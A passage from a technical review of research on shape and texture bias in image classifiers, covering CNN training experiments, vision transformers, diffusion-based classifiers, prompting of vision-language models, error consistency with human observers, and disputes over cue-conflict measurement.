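Varied images brought almost no benefit with texture labels, so variety alone was evidently not enough. The network also had to learn to give the same answer when the surface changed. This is compatible with the explanation by Mummadi and colleagues, but it means the augmentation works partly by teaching the network not to depend on one texture. It does not require a preference for shape, because all four networks still preferred texture.

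Using both labels gave the best result in each group of test images, though its lead over shape labels alone was less than one point. The benefit on familiar images was larger for bigger networks. Using both labels raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 78.6% to 79.8%, whereas training on ordinary photographs for twice as long gave 79.1%.

Li and colleagues also tested which classes are easier to recognise by shape and which by texture. A network trained with shape labels did well on obelisks and badly on fur coats. One trained with texture labels recognised brain coral but struggled with trolleybuses, because their sides can carry any advertisement.

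### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Comparing different network designs cannot easily isolate the effect of shape bias, because the design also affects robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Some used adversarial training, which alters each batch of images to make the network misclassify them and then trains the network on the altered images.

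For each group of test images, Gavrikov and Keuper calculated the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy. It is 1 if ranking the networks by shape bias gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and −1 if it gives the reverse order. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Test images | All networks | Adversarially trained | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
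| Familiar | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Corrupted or naturally difficult | −0.53 | −0.91 | None |
| New styles | None | None | 0.41 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.47 | None | None |

Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on familiar images. They were somewhat more accurate on images in new styles, except for adversarially trained networks. This makes sense because a sketch of a sheep keeps the animal's shape but not the texture of its wool. Networks with a stronger shape bias were not more accurate on corrupted images.

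Individual networks show how much the averages hide. The new styles in this table are the cartoons, paintings and toys of ImageNet-R.

| Training | Shape bias | Familiar images | Corruptions | New styles | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 12.3% |
| Mixed augmentations (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
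| Adversarial, weak attack | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, strong attack | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
| Modern training recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 39.9% |

The network trained with the modern recipe has an even stronger texture bias than the ordinary one, but performs better in every group. The network trained only on stylised images has by far the strongest shape bias in the table and the lowest accuracy under adversarial noise.

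Gavrikov and Keuper also measured Shape-ResNet, the best object detector of the 2018 study. Its shape bias was about 20%, no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's, so a preference for shape cannot explain its better object detection.

Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under adversarial noise rose with shape bias up to about 50% and then declined. The training itself probably explains the link. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarial training gives networks smoother filters, which block noise in individual pixels. Such filters would also remove fine texture, so a higher shape bias could be a side effect of the smoothing.

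A correlation across 48 networks does not establish causation, and the adversarially trained networks shared nearly all their settings. Still, such large exceptions would be hard to explain if shape bias were the main source of robustness. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reached a similar view with networks trained on augmented images. As their shape bias increased, these networks usually became more robust to style changes, but they became less robust to a group of noise tests.

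### Corruptions that damage shape

The more useful cue varies even between types of image corruption. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained two ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 of manufactured objects. For one network, they replaced about half of the training images with edge maps or similar pictures of contours. For the other, they replaced half with images whose square pieces had been shuffled, which destroys the overall shape.

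| Test images | Trained towards shape | Trained towards texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 45.6% | 41.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Frost | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |

The network trained towards shape did better on average, but worse on elastic distortion, which bends contours, and on all four types of blur, which soften them. In 2018 the network trained on stylised images also did badly on blur. The advantage of shape under noise seems to conflict with *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, so the effect probably depends on how a network acquired its shape bias as well as on how strong that bias is.

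The more useful cue depended on the kind of object. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks on only contours or only shuffled squares. On corrupted pictures of manufactured objects, contours gave 34% accuracy and shuffled squares gave 19%. On corrupted pictures of animals, contours gave 25% and shuffled squares gave 28%. Baker and colleagues had found the same difference between manufactured objects and animals with VGG-19 in 2018.

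These experiments do not cleanly separate shape from texture. Shuffling squares a quarter as wide as the picture leaves local shape intact, because one square can hold a whole ear or hoof. Shuffling also keeps the colours, which an edge map removes.

### Combining networks that use different cues

If classifiers that rely on shape and those that rely on texture fail on different images, combining them could work better than using either alone. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained some networks on edge maps and also trained BagNets, which see only small patches of an image. One of their datasets was STL-10, which contains photographs in ten classes, and they used 100 labelled images per class.

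Two edge-map networks with different starting weights tended to get the same test images right, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation between an edge-map network and a BagNet was only 0.21. Combining the predictions of an edge-map network and a BagNet gave an accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 58.2% for two edge-map networks. An ordinary network paired with an edge-map network did about as well, at 61.0%.

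Jain and colleagues got better results from co-training, in which two networks learn from each other's labels. Both networks label a set of unlabelled photographs, their most confident labels go into a shared training set, and the process repeats with more photographs each time. A new network trained on the final labels reached 67.3%. The best result was 62.2% when each network learned only from its own labels.

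Co-training also helped against a misleading cue. The researchers tinted the labelled STL-10 photographs a different colour for each class, but left the unlabelled and test photographs untinted. The BagNet learned the tints and scored 13.1% on the test, barely above guessing. After co-training with an edge-map network, it scored 55.3%. This improvement depended on having untinted unlabelled photographs. Because edge maps contain no colour, the result shows the benefit of co-training with a network that cannot use the misleading cue, and such a network need not use global shape.

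### Misleading textures in natural photographs

Most of this evidence comes from edited images. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture's effect in ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. They found that over 90% of the photographs contained a texture that did not match the one most typical of the correct class.

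To identify textures, the researchers ran 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures through ResNet-50 and recorded which object labels each texture produced. For example, the network often labelled grids "window screen". They then compared the network's output for a photograph with its usual outputs for the 56 textures and chose the closest match. They therefore tended to count a photograph as having a grid texture if the network labelled it "window screen".

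The 90% figure is therefore partly circular, because the method relies on the network's prediction instead of measuring the texture in the photograph directly. If the network mistook a lizard for a window screen because of the lizard's pose, the method would still record a grid. ResNet-50 also gets almost every image in ImageNet-A wrong, so a large mismatch would be likely whatever caused the errors.

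To check the method against human judgement, Hoak and colleagues had ten graduate students choose the best of four textures for each of 200 photographs. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The method evidently picks up some visible texture, but those photographs came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, not ImageNet-A. Several ImageNet-A photographs that the network labelled "honeycomb" share a similar pattern, so misleading textures probably cause some of the errors on that dataset, but it is unclear how many.

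A preference for shape has not solved the problem of generalisation. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, the network with a shape bias of 81% classified 2.4% of ImageNet-A images correctly, while the best network classified 16.7% correctly with a shape bias of 17%.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Suppressing texture does not guarantee that a network will use shape instead. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained on both labels) found that reducing a network's use of one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. They called this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

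Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier has three cues for telling sheep from goats, all of them correct in every training photograph. For sheep, the background has the value 10, a copyright tag 5 and the outline 1. For goats, the values are −10, −5 and −1. As in the example of the shorn sheep, long training leads to the smallest weights that give every sheep a score of at least 1 and every goat a score of at most −1. The background then supplies 79% of the score, the tag 20% and the outline 1%.

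Suppose researchers swap the backgrounds at random. The background no longer helps to predict the label, so its best weight is zero. The tag then supplies 96% of the score, and the outline, which the researchers wanted the classifier to use, supplies only 4%. The repair would appear to have worked in a test with new backgrounds, but the classifier would mislabel any animal whose tag indicated the wrong class.

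*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises evaluations because they usually check whether a model avoids one known shortcut, not whether it has learned something relevant to the task. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of edited images covers only some of them. *MiMu* (2025) tries to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers but leaves open how they interact. Stylised photographs may also retain some shortcuts, because repainting a sheep's wool leaves the layout of the field around it largely intact.

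## 2021 to 2026: transformers, larger datasets and language supervision

Most of the networks described so far are CNNs trained on ImageNet. One of them, a ResNet-50, had a shape bias of 22% on the 2018 cue-conflict images, compared with 96% for people. From 2021 on, researchers gave the same test to transformers, to models trained on hundreds or thousands of times more images, and to models that learned from text as well as pictures. Shape bias rose to 87% for a very large transformer and 99% for an image generator. But blurring the test pictures can raise a model's shape bias just as much, and even the models with the most human-like scores make different mistakes from people.

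### Vision transformers and patch size

A vision transformer can relate distant parts of a picture from its first layer, so it might use shape more than a CNN does. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that transformers had a higher shape bias than CNNs and made errors more like people's. Further training on altered images raised the shape bias of a transformer and a ResNet about equally, but the ResNet lost more accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) compared transformers with BiT, a family of large CNNs. Most of the transformers classified images by shape more often and by texture less often than BiT did, and the difference was greater for larger transformers.

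Patch size also affects shape bias. Doubling the side of each patch from 16 to 32 pixels cuts the usual 196 patches to 49. Both *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* and *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that transformers with the larger patches more often named the shape in images whose shape and texture conflicted. *FlexiViT* (2022), which describes a transformer that works with many patch sizes, also found a higher shape bias with larger patches, but mainly because the model got worse at naming the texture. One possible reason is that a 32-pixel patch puts four times as many pixel values into a single vector, which leaves less room for fine detail.

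A single transformer can classify images mostly by shape or mostly by texture. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) added a second summary vector, a "shape token", beside the usual class token. The shape token was trained to reproduce the answers of a ResNet-50 that had learned from stylised images. With the same picture and the rest of the network unchanged, the finished model could then answer mostly by shape from the shape token and mostly by texture from the class token.

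*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied figure and ground, or which side of a contour belongs to the object. It trained simple classifiers to predict this from the internal values of several transformers. For most of the models, the classifiers worked just as well with randomised textures. Contours are therefore enough for these models to separate an object from its background, though this is easier than naming the object.

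### How transformers and a CNN represent texture

A stronger preference for shape does not necessarily make a model worse at texture. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (July 2026), de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues compared VGG-19 with the transformers CLIP, DINO-v2 and iGPT. They made three simplified versions of each of 5,640 photographs of textures. One was made with the Gram-matrix method of Gatys and colleagues, one was a grey texture with matching statistics at several scales, and one was a pattern of black and white squares.

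The researchers then checked whether a model treated the versions alike. If two photographs of braids produce similar internal values in the model, their simplified versions should also produce values similar to each other. In the transformers, the photographs and the two richer versions matched very closely, scoring 0.9 or more in CLIP on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In VGG-19 the score was about 0.1.

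Fifty-one people saw three textures at a time for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. They confused the types of texture that the transformers represented similarly, but VGG-19's values did not predict the participants' mistakes.

De Paolis and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains the difference, but their evidence is limited. Four types of texture give only six pairs, so each correlation with people uses six data points, all from braided textures. VGG-19 is the only CNN in the comparison, so the difference could also come from something particular to that model. They also say that all four models learned from ImageNet, but CLIP learned from captioned web images.

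The measurement may also be flawed. The team averaged the transformers' values over all positions in the picture but describes no such step for VGG-19. If VGG-19's values kept their positions, two pieces of the same braid would count as different whenever their strands lay in different places. That would explain the oddest result. VGG-19's values for the photographs had little in common with its values for the textures, even though the Gram-matrix method had built those textures to match VGG-19's own statistics.

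### Fifty-two models and the role of language

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the period in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including the conflict images, sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise or blur. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers to the same pictures, each shown for a fifth of a second.

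Several kinds of model had a higher shape bias than ordinary CNNs, but none reached the human level. Across five adversarially trained ResNet-50s, shape bias increased with the strength of the adversarial training. Stronger training also made these networks less robust to random image distortions, and rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. More training images improved accuracy on altered images more than any change of design did. The best models, trained on 14 million to 940 million images, matched or beat people on most of the 17 test sets.

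CLIP came close to people on all the main measures, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not make it more robust. They also looked at a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method, which matches pictures to captions, and it did very badly on altered pictures. The method seemed to work only in combination with a transformer.

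*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) tested two ways of using language that need no captions. The explicit method gives a written description of each class to a language model with fixed weights, then penalises the image network when its similarities between pictures differ from the similarities between the descriptions. If the descriptions of a sheep and a truck have a similarity of 0.1 and the network gives a picture of each a similarity of 0.5, that pair adds (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 to the penalty before averaging. The implicit method passes the image features through a fixed piece of a language model on their way to the classifier, without this penalty.

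Both methods shifted answers from texture towards shape on the team's own conflict images. The explicit method also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6%. Both methods reduced reliance on the background much less than reliance on texture. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network recognised 12.5% of waterbirds on land, the explicit method 18.2% and the implicit method 20.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, the explicit method added 9.1 points to the accuracy of a ResNet-50, which is a CNN, but only 1.4 points to that of a transformer.

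### Image generators as classifiers

In 2023, two kinds of model came close to the human score or passed it. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) described ViT-22B, which was more than five times as large as any earlier vision transformer of its type, and reported the closest match with people so far on shape and texture. A few months later, *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported even higher scores for three text-to-image generators, programs that make pictures from written descriptions.

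Two of these, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures with the help of a caption. To classify a picture, the researchers add random noise to it and have the model restore it once for each possible label, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The right label should help the model most, so the label whose restoration comes closest to the original wins. They repeat this at many noise levels and choose the label y that minimises the average of

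w(t) × ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the picture, x_t is the picture with noise of level t (from 0 to 1), and x̃ is the restoration. For Stable Diffusion, x is a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. The weight w(t) is e^(−7t), which is 0.50 at t = 0.1 but only 0.03 at t = 0.5, so errors under light noise get the most weight. Suppose a picture has the shape of a dog and the texture of a clock. With light noise (t = 0.1), the restoration error is 10 for "dog" and 12 for "clock". With heavier noise (t = 0.5), it is 60 for "dog" and 40 for "clock". The weighted sum is lower for "dog" (6.8) than for "clock" (7.2), so the model classifies the picture as "dog".

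The third generator, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece and can directly calculate how probable the picture is under each label. All three methods use the principle that, if every label is equally likely beforehand, the best label is the one that makes the picture most probable.

The table gives the scores that Jaini and colleagues report.

| Model | What it learned from | Input width | Shape bias |
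|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million labelled images | 224 pixels | 21% |
| Transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million labelled images | 224 pixels | 42% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 400 million images with text | 224 pixels | 57% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 400 million images with text | 224 pixels | 80% |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion images | 384 pixels | 87% |
| Parti | Generating images from text | 256 pixels | 92% |
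| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 512 pixels | 93% |
| Imagen | Generating images from text | 64 pixels | 99% |

Individual people scored between 92% and 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range. But the models differ in data, size, resolution and training objective all at once, as Jaini and colleagues acknowledge. Prompt wording also affects the scores. CLIP's usual score of 57% averages over 80 prompts, while the generators used one. With one prompt, CLIP reached 80%. This is the fairer comparison, and it closes more than half of the gap between CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

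### Blur and the generative objective

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training hides fine texture and pushes a model towards coarse shape. They added the same kind of noise to ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on them. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too. A CNN can therefore reach most of a generative model's shape bias without generative training.

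A simpler explanation for Imagen's shape bias is that it shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) did the same to the test pictures for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Shrinking each picture to 64 pixels and enlarging it again raised the model's shape bias from 60% to 91% without retraining. A moderate blur raised it to 96%, the same as the human figure. Even an ordinary ResNet-101 reached 80% on blurred pictures.

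Given these results, a high score on blurred pictures reflects a model's ability to recognize shape more than a preference for shape over texture, because blurring removes most of the competing texture. Low resolution does not obviously explain why the other two generators, Parti and Stable Diffusion, scored above 90%, since they received much larger pictures.

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one CNN on the same data, varying only how much the training objective favoured predicting the label over modelling the image itself. Shape bias changed with the objective and was closest to the human score at a mixture of the two, rather than at either extreme.

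A human-like score on shape and texture also does not measure how much a model relies on context. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that diffusion classifiers depended substantially more on the background than an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder did.

### Vision-language models and the wording of the prompt

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model, which then answers questions about the picture. This gives users a new way to influence which cue the model uses, because they can ask for one. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed the conflict images to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each picture. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, so all of the models preferred shape, but much less strongly than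 humans, whose shape bias is 96%. When the models wrote short captions instead, most scored similarly, but one fell to 38.2%.

In the study's direct comparison of 11 models with their own image encoders, five had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six a lower one, with differences from −9.5 to +7.4 points. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model therefore changes shape bias in some cases but does not reliably increase it. This result is less clear than the abstract's contrast between the models' tendency to use shape and the behaviour of a plain image encoder.

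The encoder evidently passes both cues to the language model, which then selects one. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the answer probabilities in three models and found that nearly all of the probability went to a single answer. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the pictures.

The researchers then changed the question, for instance to "Identify the primary shape in the image." Asking for the shape usually made little difference, while asking for the texture changed the answers more. They also had another language model write prompts and use the resulting scores to write new ones. For the most flexible model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, this search moved shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the range doesn't show what a user could expect on new images.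 A larger language model was no easier to steer. People were also hard to steer, with a shape bias of about 70% in the 2018 test even when told to ignore the shape.

### Cue conflicts in the models of 2026

The most recent results are from *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026), which tested open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 to 3.8, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 families. The researchers built seven new cue conflicts and collected ten human answers for every picture. None of the seven sets shape against texture. The closest combines the coarse detail (low spatial frequencies) of one photograph with the fine detail of another. A second conflict combines the phase of one picture, which determines where its light and dark bands fall, with the amplitude of another, which determines how strong each band is. The table shows how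 often people and three of the models chose the first cue in four of the conflicts.

| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse or fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Phase or amplitude | 97.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Foreground or background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Pictured object or written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |

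People favoured coarse detail much more than the models did, which fits the earlier finding that blur makes models answer more like people. Models and people agreed almost completely on phase. Phase determines where contours lie, so these models do not classify pictures by overall statistics alone. The "background" in the foreground test is another photograph partly covered by the first, so the test is less informative about context than one might expect from its name.

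Prompts worked very well for some cues. When told to name the left or right picture, the models did so at least 99.8% of the time, and they could also switch between naming the object and naming the written word. But asking for coarse detail raised that choice to only 56.5% to 67.5% in the models that the study reports in detail. Giving the models five worked examples was less useful than giving them instructions. Examples meant to make Gemma-4-12B choose the upper of two pictures reduced how often it did so from 69.1% to 8.4%.

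The cues that resisted prompting were often hard to read from the encoder's output, so the language model may have received little information about them. To get around this, Gavrikov and colleagues trained a few extra vectors and added them to the image's patches inside the encoder, whose own weights stayed fixed. With these vectors, the models followed the requested level of detail, or the foreground or background, 87 to 99% of the time, compared with at most 68% when the same models were prompted.

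### Errors on the same pictures

If a model recognises objects the way people do, it should find the same pictures hard. Researchers measure this with error consistency, also called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that a model and a person both get a picture right or both get it wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

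Early results suggested that networks with more shape bias also have higher error consistency with people, but part of this link follows from the arithmetic. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) lists four networks with shape biases of 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4%, whose error consistency (κ) with people on conflict images was 0.066, 0.068, 0.098 and 0.195 respectively. Only the shape counts as correct on these images, so a network that relies on texture gets most of them wrong. If people are right 80% of the time and the network 20%, κ cannot exceed about 0.12, whichever images the network gets wrong.

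The link is much weaker across all 17 sets of altered pictures. The table combines figures from Jaini and colleagues and Wolff and colleagues.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and test | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
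| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

CLIP has a far lower shape bias than ViT-22B or Stable Diffusion, but its errors are slightly more like people's. Adding noise nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias but made its errors less human-like. A shape bias close to 96% is therefore poor evidence that a model classifies images the way people do.

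In the 2021 comparison, more accurate models made more human-like errors on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict images and blurred photographs. This was not true on the other 12 image sets, even when the models were more accurate than people. Most models made similar errors to one another, even those with very different designs and objectives. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the same shortcuts from similar training images.

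A model much more accurate than people makes too few errors to match theirs. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on these tests is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Three versions of ViT-22B, adapted to different picture sizes, show a similar trade-off. Jaini and colleagues reported accuracies of 84%, 80% and 64% for these versions, with error consistencies of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.28 respectively.

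Blurring the pictures brought OpenCLIP's consistency with people more than half of the way to the level people show with each other. Wolff and colleagues think this works because the human eye and early visual system also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The blur that gave the most human-like errors was close to the one that best matches human sensitivity at a viewing time of a fifth of a second. With longer viewing, people can use finer detail and move their eyes, so a model that matches them on this test may not match them in everyday vision.

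## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over how to measure cue use

Most published shape bias scores come from the conflict images that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018, but since 2022 several groups have argued that those images are a poor test. Whitening their backgrounds shifts an ordinary ResNet-50 from a very strong preference for texture to a slight preference for shape. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs instead of using conflict images, and concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. In 2026, a reply found more reliance on texture when removing each cue did similar damage, and a position paper argued that the design of CNNs makes them prefer texture. The groups often measured different things, so their results conflict less than their titles do.

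### Conflict images on a white background

In the 2018 images, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, so the cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin behind it. Tartaglini and colleagues faded this background to white in six steps. They also compared images in threes, as Ritter and colleagues had done, but replaced the colour match with a texture match, so every trial produced a choice between shape and texture. The 2018 score, by contrast, leaves out answers that match neither cue.

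An ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials with the textured background and in slightly more than half with a white background. Transformers, including CLIP, chose shape in 70 to 80% of trials with the white background.

An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape fairly often, which suggested that the test was flawed. The two images with the same shape had the same outline in the same place, so overlapping pixels alone could make them similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore varied the objects' size and placed them at random positions, and all the models still chose shape more often than texture. They then combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures. When these objects were placed at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape at about the chance rate, and the trained one chose it more often. But most models chose shape less often as the objects grew larger, and some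 preferred texture at the largest sizes.

A white background may in turn favour shape, since it gives the object a sharper outline than most photographs do. Other details must matter too, since Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) and Geirhos's team also put textured objects on plain backgrounds and did not find this shift to shape. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that filling a silhouette with part of another picture erases the contours inside the object, which their own images kept.

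### Ignoring texture without using global shape

A second possible weakness of a high shape bias is that a network might ignore texture but use local shape instead of the arrangement of the whole object. Wen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) with 2,400 ImageNet photographs. They made two scrambled copies of each photograph with the Gram-matrix method, which keeps local patterns but loses their arrangement. A model then saw all three pictures and had to pick the odd one out, which should be the original.

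The picture with the largest average distance from the other two, measured between the values in the model's final layer, counts as the model's choice. For example, if the original is 0.6 from the first copy and 0.5 from the second, and the copies are 0.3 apart, the averages are 0.55 for the original, 0.45 for the first copy and 0.40 for the second, so the original is the model's choice. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

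Thirty-two people saw the three pictures together for 0.8 seconds and were right in 85.5% of trials. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.4%, but the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored only 52.6%. Training on stylised images evidently made the network less sensitive to texture without making it more sensitive to arrangement. In an example with an owl, the pixels that most affected this network's answer were still around the eye.

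Oddly, the test's highest score, 93.7%, came from a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which did better than people. The scrambled copies come from the same software and may share small flaws that the original lacks, so a model could pass by detecting those flaws. The scores support the idea that resisting texture and noticing arrangement are separate abilities better than they measure how well a model uses global shape.

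### Three objections and a different test

Burgert and colleagues presented the most direct challenge to the 2018 study at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They had three objections to how it measured shape and texture:

- **Mixed cues:** The "texture" also contains colour and local shape. In an image of a boat with the texture of chairs, pieces of chair remain visible.
- **Too much texture:** The texture covers the background as well as the object. Many CNNs average their evidence over the whole picture, so a cue that covers more of it has more influence. If an object fills a third of the image, extending its texture to the background triples the texture's area.
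- **Icons:** People answered by clicking small pictures of objects in outline, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Tartaglini and colleagues' results support the second objection. But some advantage for texture is natural, because far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, as Quanta Magazine noted in 2019. The third objection concerns only the human score. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead of icons in their own experiment, but they tested people on ordinary photographs, so the experiment does not show how much the icons mattered in 2018.

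For that experiment, Burgert and colleagues selected 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and altered each in four ways:

- **Global shape:** They cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces.
- **Local shape:** They did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which gives 36 pieces about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** They applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. Fine patterns fade, while strong edges mostly survive.
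- **Colour:** They converted the photograph to grey.

Twenty people each saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise mask. They could answer "not clear" instead of choosing a category. The researchers counted a network as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, but taking its most probable category as its answer led to nearly the same pattern.

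The table gives accuracy on the original photographs and the share that remained after each change. The second ResNet-50 has the same design as the first but was trained with a modern recipe.

| | Original accuracy | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.4% | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
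| ResNet-50, modern | 93.1% | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 92.9% | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. The modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept without local shape, so the network's architecture cannot be the only reason for the 28%. But better training did not help every architecture, since EfficientNet kept only 24%. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

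The conclusion depends on cutting the photographs into a 6 by 6 grid. When the researchers cut them into nine pieces instead, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy, slightly less than the 20% it lost when they smoothed the texture. By this measure, it relied on global shape no more than on texture.

### Why the 28% is hard to interpret

How the photographs were chosen affects the comparison between networks. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added others by hand where it was confident about too few. This probably explains why the ordinary ResNet-50 scored higher on the original photographs than every other network they tested, including much newer ones. Because its starting score was inflated, it could also fall further. The selection also favours photographs with whatever cues a ResNet-50 responds to most strongly.

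A bigger problem is that the changes differed in strength. A filter with almost the same settings as in the main experiment left 55% and 49% of the original fine detail, according to the researchers' two measures of it. The 6 by 6 shuffle left only 21% and 15% of the edge structure, also according to two measures. The experiment therefore compares results on images that have lost about half their texture with results on images that have lost about four fifths of their shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it.

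Shuffling also adds false edges to the picture. Rearranging thirty-six pieces creates ten straight seams, five in each direction, where a piece of sky may meet a piece of hoof. A network could fail because of these edges even if every piece contained enough information to identify the object.

The pieces probably do contain enough information to classify the images. In Brendel and Bethge's tests, BagNet-33 reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on the 1,000 ImageNet classes from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The pieces in the finer shuffle are slightly larger, and the networks tested on them had to distinguish only 16 categories. If ResNet-50 used each piece separately, as a BagNet would, shuffling the pieces should not have reduced its accuracy by nearly three quarters.

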